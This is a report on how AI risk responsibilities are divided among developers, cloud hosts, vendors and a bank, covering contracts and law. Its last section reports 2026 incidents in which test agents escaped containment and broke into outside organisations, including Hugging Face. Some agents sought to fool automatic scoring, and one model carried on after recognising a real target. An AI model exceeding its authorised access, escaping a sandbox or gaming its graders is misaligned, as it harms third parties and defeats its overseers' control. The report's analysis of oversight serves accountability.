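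Microsoft holds that a company never delegates accountability for its data, which is stricter on the customer than CoSAI's approach. When staff use outside chatbots, CoSAI makes the chatbot's supplier accountable for data governance and the employer responsible only for doing the work. If a loan officer pastes an applicant's income and debts into a chatbot, the applicant is unlikely to accept that only the chatbot's maker is accountable, so the bank should follow Microsoft's rule.

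The World Economic Forum's Presidio framework divides roles among model creators, companies that adapt a model, people who use the model directly, and people who use an application built on it. It places monitoring for drift, a gradual change in how well a model performs, in the phase when a company adapts the model. CoSAI expects the developer to document versions and changes. The two are compatible if the developer announces each change and the adapting company measures its effect. But Presidio has no separate role for a cloud host, so a company that relied on it alone might not ask who reports changes to the host's filters.

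The Forum also recommends adding safeguards as early as possible, which software engineers call "shift left". This works well for questions about weapons, because the developer can train the model to refuse them before anyone buys it, but the bank's fee tests can't happen that early.

The models also differ on who is accountable for an agent's actions. In CoSAI's model, this depends on how independently the agent works, on a scale from 0 to 5. When a person starts every step, the organisation using the agent is accountable. When the agent carries out approved plans or works alone within set limits, whoever built the application is accountable. At the two highest levels, the supplier of the agent platform shares accountability.

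The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) makes one "Agent Owner" ultimately accountable for everything the agent does, and the owner can't delegate that accountability. The model builds on an earlier set of 247 control objectives, which the Alliance divides among five roles: the cloud host, the model developer, the company that supplies the platform connecting models to other software, the application developer and the customer.

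The difference doesn't affect the refund agent, which the bank built and runs itself. If the bank had bought the agent from a vendor, CoSAI would make the vendor accountable for building the approval steps and enforcing the limits. The Alliance would still assign a single owner, presumably the bank. The bank would do well to plan on the Alliance's rule, since account holders will complain to the bank no matter who wrote the agent.

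### Ten controls at the bank

CoSAI's basic principle is that each component or activity should have exactly one accountable party, but its summary table doesn't follow it. For a model on rented machines, the table labels the application layer both "customer-owned", defined as full accountability for the customer, and "provider-managed", meaning the provider owns and operates it. The detailed lists resolve most of this conflict by assigning the machines to the provider and what runs on them to the customer. Still, a company can't simply copy the summary table into its contracts.

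The bank therefore has to draw up its own table. The one below is for the refund agent, which uses a hosted model and a vendor's guardrail, gateway and governance platform. It covers the monitoring arrangement in which the bank's own staff review misuse alerts. "Does" marks the party that performs the control, "helps" a party that supplies a tool or part of the work, and "can check" anyone able to test whether the control works.

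| Control | Developer | Cloud host | Independent vendor | Bank | Likely gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect serious misuse | Helps | Does | Helps | Can check | Two parties: host and bank each leave ordinary scams to the other |
| Review misuse alerts | – | Helps | – | Does, can check | Nobody: alerts reach an inbox that no one watches |
| Mask personal data | – | Helps | Helps | Does, can check | Two parties: the bank trusts the default settings, and the vendor expects the bank to change them |
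| Resist hidden instructions | Helps | Helps | Helps | Does, can check | Two parties: the bank trusts the filter, and the vendor expects tight permissions behind it |
| Limit the agent's access | – | Helps | Helps, can check | Does, can check | Nobody: access from early testing stays open |
| Enforce refund limits | – | – | Helps, can check | Does, can check | Two parties: two teams keep separate copies of the limit |
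| Test answers about fees | – | – | Helps | Does, can check | Nobody: the bank relies on the system card |
| Test refunds for unfairness | Helps | – | Helps | Does, can check | Nobody: the bank relies on the developer's bias tests |
| Retest after a model change | Helps | Helps | Helps | Does, can check | Nobody: the notice goes to someone who has left |
| Stop a faulty agent | – | Helps | Helps | Does, can check | Nobody: no one with authority is on duty at night |

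The bank does the work in nine of the ten rows, even though it pays three other companies for protection. Their help matters, but someone still has to set a filter's threshold, and someone using a governance platform has to notice that a model has changed.

A control assigned to one company can still lack an owner within it. "Bank" in the table could mean the customer service department, the programmers, the security team or the compliance department. The head of customer service should probably own the fee tests, because customer service staff know the right answers, and the security team should probably own the alerts. Naming an owner and a deputy for each row would be more useful than adding another column.

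Fairness checks are easy to overlook because the model developer and its customer each have a duty with that label. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* has auditors examine the developer's safeguards against bias. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) has the customer monitor outputs for quality and fairness. Both companies could have a fairness document on file even though nobody had compared the refunds given to fluent and less fluent writers of English.

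In most rows the bank would be checking its own work, so whoever does the work should not also check it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells auditors to confirm that a customer doesn't rely solely on its suppliers' audits, and calls for an independent assessment at least once a year. The bank's internal auditors could rerun a sample of the fee disputes.

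The bank has to rely mostly on documents to check its suppliers. CoSAI suggests asking a developer for model cards (its descriptions of each model), details of the training data, bias evaluations and the results of attempts to break the model. A customer should get a summary of security tests from the cloud host, along with commitments on incident response times and a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor examines whether security controls worked over a period of time. A vendor of agents should supply documents on how the agent behaves and how a person can override it. These documents cover much of the work the table lists for suppliers.

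Companies need to test human override as well as document it. For agents that work under approval or supervision, CoSAI calls for quarterly tests with written results. For more independent agents, it calls for a test every month or after each deployment.

### What companies do in practice

Surveys suggest that many companies have begun to assign these jobs but haven't finished. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, which the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) produced with Credo AI, found that 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, as were over 85% of those using AI. The work involved privacy, legal, security, IT and several other departments.

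According to Captain Compliance's *Unveiling the Future of AI Governance*, the survey covered more than 670 professionals in 45 countries and territories in spring 2024. The data are more than two years old. They may also make companies' governance look better than it is, since people who work in governance are likely to work at companies that have it, and Credo AI sells governance software.

No single department has clearly taken charge since then. Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI Governance Center, told AdExchanger in May 2026 that "there isn't a consistent model yet." The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report* found that respondents were more confident of complying with the EU's AI Act when the privacy department had primary responsibility, with 67% of that group confident. Their confidence doesn't show that their companies comply, and a company that has put one department in charge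 may be better organised in other ways too.

Assigning an owner to AI risk may not help much if that person has no plan for incidents. Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) reports that most enterprises have a sense of who owns AI risk, but few know what happens when the risk turns into an incident. Schellman is an audit firm that sells AI governance services, so it gains from such findings. But a much larger poll by ISACA, a professional body whose members include IT auditors and security staff, had similar results. *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) found gaps in incident response, training and policy, and 90% of respondents believed that employees in their organisation were using AI.

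The best recent figures on testing before use come from the World Economic Forum's *The trends reshaping cybersecurity*. In its 2026 survey, 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% is made up of 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that assess them once. The Forum published the survey with the consulting firm Accenture, according to TechRadar's *Businesses are finally taking action to crack down on AI security risks*.

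Roughly a third of organisations had no process for checking an AI tool's security before they used it. This is the nearest available measure of how many rely on their suppliers' controls alone. The true share is probably higher for most of the rows in the bank's table, because the question covered only security. A company could count a tool as assessed after reading the supplier's security report, without testing any of the tool's answers.

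The 24% with a one-time check are also more exposed than they may realise. An ISACA article compares the developer to a car manufacturer, the platform company to a dealer and the customer to a driver. The comparison works for the driver's duty to drive carefully, but a developer can replace a model overnight, while a manufacturer rarely does that with an engine.

### When a failure crosses the layers

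Critics of these models object that real failures rarely stay in one layer. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, by an author whose company looks for security flaws, describes flaws that the company's researchers reported in several AI tools. The flaws let outsiders steal data, exploit AI browsers or plant false information in a system's memory. Almost all the vendors replied, "It's not our problem." They accepted responsibility for the model but treated prompt injection, browser flaws and user error as out of scope.

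The article doesn't name the vendors, so nobody can check whether its description is fair. A vendor can also have good reasons to reject a report, for example if the attack requires the user to install malicious software first. But the pattern is plausible, because each vendor can point to a diagram that puts the flaw in someone else's layer. The author proposes a clearer shared model, though a vendor could also use that one to avoid the work.

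The company using the AI usually bears the consequences, however the contract assigns the controls. CoSAI cites Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a traveller wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had to pay him $812.02, regardless of who had built the chatbot. If the bank's agent wrongly refuses a refund, the account holder, who has never seen the contract, will likewise blame the bank.

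SiliconANGLE goes further and argues that a map of technical layers is the wrong tool for agents. An agent with valid permissions can email customer records to the wrong person even when every layer works. Its analysts propose tracing each decision through five steps instead: what the business wanted, who gave the agent authority, what the agent did, what changed as a result, and who corrects any mistakes.

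They consider the last step the least developed. Suppose a faulty update makes the refund agent pay 60 refunds over a weekend, 20 of them by mistake. Restoring Friday's backup of the ledger would also erase the 40 correct refunds, so a clerk has to check all 60. At $18 each, the mistakes total $360, and the bank may decide to let people keep the money. Somebody needs the authority to decide that, and somebody has to declare the agent safe to restart. Neither decision belongs to any of Microsoft's three layers.

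CoSAI answers the objection about crossed layers by asking which controls failed and who repairs each one, rather than whose fault the incident was. It accepts that several controls can fail at once. In its example, a prompt injection exposes personal data, and four parties have something to fix. CoSAI leaves penalties and payment to law and contracts, so a named owner can be useful without bearing the loss, as long as they start work before the others agree on the cause.

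CoSAI supports this with reasoning and examples, not measurements of repair times. The EchoLeak case offers some support. Microsoft was plainly responsible for the repair, yet it took about five months. A named owner inside the company might have shortened that, though the delay may also have come from the difficulty of the problem.

SiliconANGLE argues that companies should name owners in advance because those that haven't settled the roles end up negotiating them during the incident. CoSAI recommends tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an invented incident, and these would be an inexpensive way for the bank to check its readiness. The bank could hold one unannounced on a Saturday evening, tell staff that the agent is refunding everyone who asks, and time how long they take to reach someone authorized to switch it off.

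## Who is answerable under contracts and law

Giving each control an owner settles who does the work. When a control fails, contracts determine which company bears the loss. Account holders have not signed the suppliers' contracts, so the law determines what they can claim.

### Three standard contracts

The table compares the standard business terms of two developers and one governance vendor: Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, OpenAI's Services Agreement and Credo AI's *Terms of Use* (2026). The OpenAI column uses the May 2025 version. A new edition replaced it in January 2026, but the main clauses seem to remain. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes the same exclusion of indirect losses from the new edition. OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers, approved in April 2026, also has the same clauses on outputs and the same cap.

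| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Credo AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who judges whether results suit the use | Customer | Customer | Customer, with no warranty of accuracy |
| Promise about the service | "As is" | Works in all material respects as documented | Works materially as documented |
| Outside claims the supplier covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
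| Outside claims the customer covers | Its inputs, and uses that break the usage policy | Its applications and content, and uses that break the agreement | Unlawful or infringing content, and breaches of the acceptable-use rules |
| Most that either side owes the other | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Main exceptions to that cap | Covering outside claims | Covering outside claims, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Covering outside claims, breaches of confidentiality, customer's breach of the acceptable-use rules |

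Indemnifying a company means defending it when a third party sues and paying what the court awards. All three suppliers would indemnify the bank if an author sued because the service had copied her work, but none would if an account holder sued because the refund agent gave a wrong or unfair answer, which is a much more likely claim.

The bank can recover losses up to the cap only if it first shows that the supplier broke a promise. Suppose the bank pays Anthropic $40,000 a year, and the agent wrongly refunds $36,000 in card fees. The loss is under the cap, but the bank would probably recover nothing, because Anthropic doesn't promise that outputs are accurate and leaves the customer to decide when a person should review them. The bank would have a better case against OpenAI if a documented feature had failed, such as one that sets the format of refund instructions. If Credo AI's platform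 doesn't work as documented, the company tries to repair it. If that fails, the customer can cancel and get back the unused part of its subscription, and Credo AI owes nothing more for that failure.

The cap could leave the bank bearing most of the cost of a data leak. Suppose a developer exposes account holders' messages through its own fault, and the bank spends $2 million on letters, lawyers and fraud monitoring. The bank could recover at most $40,000 from Anthropic, because the cap also applies to breaches of confidentiality. OpenAI lets customers claim indirect losses after such a breach, but still limits the total to a year's fees. Credo AI, the smallest of the three companies, offers the best terms on this point because it exempts confidentiality breaches from the cap, though it may also be the least able to pay.

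A large bank would try to negotiate these terms. In its government agreement, OpenAI dropped the clause that makes the customer cover claims against OpenAI. A bank can't count on the same concession, because US agencies, unlike banks, generally can't legally promise open-ended payments. Both developers send disputes to private arbitration, so few public rulings will show how these clauses work.

### Losing cover by adding a guardrail

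The bank can weaken a developer's promise by buying protection elsewhere. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude copyright claims over an output from the company's cover if the customer disabled or didn't use relevant filtering or safety features, or if someone modified the output or combined it with another company's products. A bank that switches off OpenAI's filter because it has bought a better one, or whose gateway rewrites replies, could lose this cover.

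Anthropic's exclusion is narrower because it applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the modification or combination. Masking a card number therefore shouldn't matter if the dispute is about a copied paragraph. Few people will sue over the wording of an answer about card fees, but the risk is greater with the general assistant, which staff might use to write advertisements.

### Account holders and stolen keys

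Anthropic's usage policy also covers account holders, but they have no contract with Anthropic, so the bank has to put the rules into its own terms of use. If someone breaks them and a third party sues Anthropic, the bank pays for the defence, and the cap doesn't apply.

Anthropic also requires customers to warn users that factual statements may be false and should be checked before users rely on them. The warning is awkward at a bank, because an account holder who asks whether a fee is final can only check the answer with the bank itself. The warning may not protect the bank either, since in the Air Canada case the tribunal saw no reason why the traveller should have checked the chatbot's answer against another page of the airline's site.

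Customers are also responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, including the fees. If criminals stole a bank's API key, the bank could owe the developer for their requests. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that any user is breaking the policy, and accepts no liability for the consequences. OpenAI can ask the customer to suspend a single person, but only if that person has an OpenAI account through the customer. That would help with an employee who misuses the general assistant, but not with one of the bank's account holders who misuses the refund agent.

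OpenAI makes customers who use its own agent features responsible for the actions an agent takes and for setting suitable limits. The bank built the refund agent itself, so the general agreement applies instead, but the bank's responsibility is much the same.

### What a customer may inspect

OpenAI will give a customer its latest independent security audit reports once a year. Its data processing addendum (OpenAI, 2025) also allows a customer to inspect how it handles personal data, at most once a year, at the customer's expense and only where data protection law requires it. Where the law permits, OpenAI can send a summary of its audit reports instead. Neither right would let the bank examine how a model was trained or why it treats some complaints differently.

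Anthropic's commercial terms give customers no general right to inspect, and leave the handling of personal data to a separate addendum. Credo AI's security clauses don't give customers a right to inspect either. Credo AI also forbids customers to use its service for comparative tests they intend to publish, unless it consents. This may be one reason independent evidence on governance platforms is thin, although companies have other motives for not publishing their own failures.

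### Three roles under the EU AI Act

Contracts can move losses between companies, but they can't remove the duties that the law places on each company. The EU's AI Act assigns those duties by role. A developer such as Anthropic is the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many tasks. The provider of an AI system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system in their work. The bank is both provider and deployer of its refund agent, because it built the agent and uses it.

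The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which the Act lists by use. The list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not refunding card fees. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks for as long as it is in use, check training and test data for bias, keep technical documentation, make human supervision possible and write instructions for deployers. The deployer must follow those instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people that it is being used to help make decisions about them. Before a bank first uses AI to assess creditworthiness, it must also describe in writing how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. Banks can meet some of these duties through the internal controls that financial law already requires.

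These duties don't apply yet. The 2026 amendments postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit. For AI that is a safety component of products such as toys and lifts, they now start on 2 August 2028. A bank whose agent decides on overdrafts today has about a year to prepare, although discrimination and data protection law already apply.

### What the model's provider must disclose

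Duties for providers of general-purpose models began earlier, in August 2025. Models already on the market then have until August 2027. The provider must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own duties under the Act. The Act's annex sets a minimum, which includes:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the usage policy that applies
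- its release date, its general design and the number of its parameters
- the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the type and origin of its training data.

That is more than many system cards contain, especially about training data. But the provider can withhold trade secrets, and nothing on the list would show how often the model misjudges complaints in broken English. Providers of free, openly licensed models are exempt from this duty unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The bank might therefore receive less information about the downloaded model that sorts its documents than about Claude, even though it has the downloaded model on its own machines.

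### How a customer becomes a provider

A company that only bought a system can take on a provider's duties by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The last is the one a bank is most likely to do by accident.

A bank might buy a general assistant for drafting and answering questions, and a loan officer might then use it to assess creditworthiness, asking it to rank applicants by how likely they are to repay. If the bank adopts the practice, or perhaps only tolerates it, the bank has probably become the provider of a high-risk system without writing any code. The original supplier then has to cooperate and share information, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Anthropic would find it hard to claim that it had, because its usage policy permits credit decisions under certain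 conditions.

In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested treating a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A bank that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand old complaints would fall far below that threshold.

The provider of a high-risk system must also have written agreements with its component suppliers that specify the information and technical help they will give. For an overdraft agent, those suppliers would include the guardrail and gateway vendors as well as the developer. The standard terms above were not written for that purpose, so the bank should ask each supplier for an addendum before December 2027.

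### State laws in the United States

The US has no general federal law like the AI Act, but some states regulate the largest developers. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Both laws are about catastrophes, and neither gives an account holder a legal claim over a fee.

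Some state laws regulate companies that use AI to make decisions about people, but they differ on what counts as discrimination. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, even unintentionally. Texas's AI law, which took effect the same month, bans building or using AI with the intent to discriminate, and unequal results alone don't prove intent. A hiring tool that turned away more older applicants by accident could therefore break the Illinois law but not the Texas one.

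Starting in January 2027, California's privacy rules will require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including lending, to notify people and in many cases let them opt out. Much of a bank's account data falls outside these rules because a federal financial privacy law already covers it. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 with duties for developers and deployers, but legislators postponed it before it took effect. A bank there should work from the current text rather than older summaries.

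### *Mobley v. Workday*

Most of these laws leave open whether the company that sold the software can be liable for discrimination. In the main US case on this, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, which sells software for managing staff, rather than the employers that used it. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at those companies, and every application failed. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied.

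Workday argued that it only supplied tools and that its customers made the decisions. In July 2024 the federal judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the main claims proceed. US employment law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer, and Mobley had plausibly claimed that employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday, because its software recommended some candidates and rejected others. Lin contrasted the software with a spreadsheet, which can sort applicants but takes no part in the decision.

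In May 2025 Lin preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other rejected applicants aged 40 or over can join. That July she ruled that it could include people assessed by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, which Workday denies. Workday can ask the court to break up the group once there is more evidence.

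The rulings don't bind other courts, and they rest on employment law. A bank's closest equivalent to Workday would be a vendor that sells a finished tool for accepting or refusing loan applicants. A developer is further from the decision, because it supplies a general model and the bank writes the instructions. A governance vendor is further still, because its platform doesn't accept or refuse applicants.

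In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender draws strongly on it. The agency therefore couldn't avoid those rules by arguing that the lender made the final decision.

### What bank supervisors expect

Supervisors hold the bank responsible for what its suppliers do. In June 2023 the three main US banking agencies, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, issued joint guidance on outside suppliers. It covers everything from choosing a supplier to ending the contract, and recommends closer attention where a failure would do more damage. It also advises banks to consider whether a liability cap is in proportion to the loss they could suffer. For the bank facing a possible $2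 million leak, a $40,000 cap is plainly too low. The bank could negotiate a higher cap, buy insurance or send the supplier less data.

From 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Comptroller's office advised banks to have staff independent of a model's builders test it before use, even if the bank had bought the model. In April 2026 the agencies replaced that advice with revised guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI. The new guidance still covers the bank's older statistical credit model but not its refund agent, although the bank must still run the agent safely and the guidance on suppliers still applies. The bank would be sensible to test the agent to the older standard anyway, because an examiner who finds 2,000 wrong refunds is unlikely to accept the lack of model guidance as an excuse.

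In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks since January 2025. Banks must keep a register of their technology contracts, include certain terms in those contracts and report major technology incidents to their supervisor. They remain fully responsible for complying, even when a supplier causes the problem.

### A discriminatory refusal

Suppose the bank has extended its agent to overdrafts, and the agent refuses people born abroad more often than others with the same finances. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by national origin. An applicant who wins can recover her losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages from the bank. She might have to prove intent, however, because in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, proposed to stop treating unequal results alone as a breach.

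The bank can't recover its costs from its developer, which covers only intellectual property claims. If the applicant sued Anthropic on a theory like Mobley's, Anthropic could even ask the bank to defend it, because the claim relates to data the bank supplied. The bank could reply that Anthropic's terms exclude claims to the extent that they arise from Anthropic's own violation of the law. OpenAI's May 2025 clause, which covers any claim related to the customer's own application, has no matching exclusion. So even if courts extend liability to suppliers, customers may end up paying under their contracts.

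The bank must give the applicant its actual main reasons for the refusal, normally within 30 days of her application, so the agent can't just write a plausible explanation. In the EU, from December 2027, the bank, as provider, will also have to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as discrimination law. The developer has nothing to report under SB 53, since nobody was in danger of catastrophic harm.

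A governance platform's records could prove when the bank approved the overdraft feature, who signed, and whether anyone compared refusals between groups. But to prove why the agent refused this applicant, the bank needs its own log of the prompt, the reply, the model version and the rule that its software applied. The platform's records may also help the applicant. If nobody updated the intake form when the agent began to handle overdrafts, the records will show that the bank had registered a credit system as a refund tool.

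The bank also has to keep the records long enough. An applicant generally has five years to sue under the US credit law, and a provider under the AI Act must keep its technical documentation for ten years. Credo AI keeps a customer's data for 30 days after a subscription ends and may then delete it. A bank that changes vendors should export all its data first, or put a longer retention period in its order form, which overrides the standard terms.

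### An unauthorised refund

In the other case, the agent refunds the second fee to people who really do have two cards, at a cost of $36,000. No account holder has lost anything, so nobody sues, and the bank bears the loss. It could try to take the money back, but at $18 per refund, the staff work and complaints would probably cost more than the bank recovered.

The bank has its best claim against a supplier if a rule check failed. If its gateway vendor had documented that the product blocks refunds above $25, and the product let through a $40 refund, the bank could prove the fault from a single log entry. Even then, under terms like Credo AI's, the bank would get a repair or part of its subscription fee back, not the $40. Proving that a language model fell short of a promise is much harder, because developers promise so little about what it will write.

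The bank probably doesn't have to report the refunds to anyone outside. Refunding fees isn't a high-risk use under the AI Act. US banks must tell their regulator within 36 hours about computer incidents that seriously disrupt their business, but a loss of this size wouldn't qualify. That changes if someone tricked the agent on purpose, because US banks must file a suspicious activity report on suspected crimes of $5,000 or more if they can identify a suspect, and of $25,000 or more even if they can't. A fraud ring that took $36,000 in small refunds would be over both limits, but each refund would be far below them, so the bank would notice only if someone added them up.

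The platform's records matter less here. They could show that the head of customer service approved a $25 limit and that nobody proposed a cap on total spending. The ledger shows which refunds the bank paid, and the gateway's log shows which agent requested them. To prove that a refund was wrong, a clerk still has to look up whether the account holder had one card or two.

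## Who checks the developers and the vendors

The bank can settle a dispute over an $18 refund because it owns the records. It has no records of the models that a developer is still training, testing or using internally, and the standard contracts give it no right to inspect them. In 2026 several such models broke into the systems of outside organisations.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype when agents running on them escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a large online library of AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) dates the peak of the attack to 11–13 July.

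Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert at OpenAI followed on 19 July, and on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments, and that its agents had also reached other outside systems. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The agents were running without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public products, so the live classifiers that check a bank's requests did not apply to them.

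Hugging Face published its own analysis on 29 July. OpenAI published its 37-page report on 26 August, together with 91 pages by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. METR is a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. OpenAI had also asked CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done (OpenAI, 2026). CrowdStrike is one of OpenAI's business partners, so its confirmation carries less weight than METR's.

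noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives the terms of METR's work. Three researchers spent six days in total at OpenAI and took no payment for the assessment. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. They also corrected the usual explanation, which was that the agents wanted the answers to their test. The agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it. Hugging Face's own logs could hardly have shown that.

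Forlini reports that OpenAI asked for a review of 7–13 July only, while noze says the review started from 26 June but concentrated on the same week. Either scope leaves out most of the period in which OpenAI missed the warning signs, so the public depends on OpenAI's own report for the rest.

### Three organisations that Claude broke into

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The tests used an environment belonging to Irregular, a contractor that builds security tests for AI developers. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

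The worst case exposed login details and a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, harmful software that Claude had published ran on 15 outside computers, including one at a security company. Claude then used that company's credentials to get further in. The third organisation temporarily lost control of one application.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and told the three organisations on 27 July. The earliest incident dated from April and went undetected for about three months. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic worked with Irregular on the review and was arranging for METR to do a separate one with access to all the transcripts.

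Anthropic thinks these incidents were closer to operational failures than failures of the models' values, because the models had reason to think that everything they found was part of the exercise. That is fair for most of the runs, but Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on. An unreleased, newer model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic rightly warns that three isolated incidents can't show whether newer models behave better.

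Meta and Google also had incidents in tests that Irregular ran. Developers that share a contractor may share its mistakes.

The bank's AI controls would not have helped here, or against the espionage operation on fifty organisations. If a developer's test agent attacked the bank, the bank would depend on its ordinary network security. That might be enough in some cases, since Anthropic says Claude used only basic techniques.

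METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants developers to track such incidents systematically and outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would need to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

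### Testing by invitation

External evaluators are outside bodies that test a developer's models or practices. OpenAI has let some of them try early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, they looked at whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive people, undermine oversight, help plan laboratory work or attack computer systems.

Anthropic lists METR, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, among its outside testers. The UK institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it too relies on developers' agreement. Its testers can still embarrass a developer, as they showed by making quick progress towards a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5.

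Testing before release has a weakness, because both companies' agents did their damage during tests. METR tried to cover that stage in a pilot from 16 February to 16 March 2026, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers can't verify that, but without the statement they couldn't know whether a gap in the report was important.

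Outside review can change what a developer publishes. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research, then updated its review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the update. METR also published an appendix on how the two versions of its review differed, so readers can see whether it softened its view after talking to the company.

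### Evaluators inside the company

After the summer's incidents, both companies promised to let outsiders work inside them with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic named Accenture first, on 18 September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators may see or how they should report.

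METR followed on 15 October. Six of its staff received company computers, office space and access to the internal tools that Anthropic's risk teams use. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to colleagues. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so independent evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto what the evaluator METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR may then tell the public whether it thinks the removal was justified.

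Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR alone in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the bottom tier see less, carry out narrow reviews and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the bottom tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

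Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is only partly right, because bank examiners have legal authority to be there, demand records and order changes, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can only publish its findings.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and advises readers to treat the findings as those of a pilot. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security is far more enthusiastic and hopes other developers will follow. Krell seems right that a small team can cover only part of a lab's work. METR's three researchers did valuable work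 at OpenAI, but they examined a single incident and focused mostly on a single week.

### OpenAI's version

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of employee-level access.

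Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

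Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues ignored an alert in May, but the logs don't show it. Under that last rule, the public would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement.

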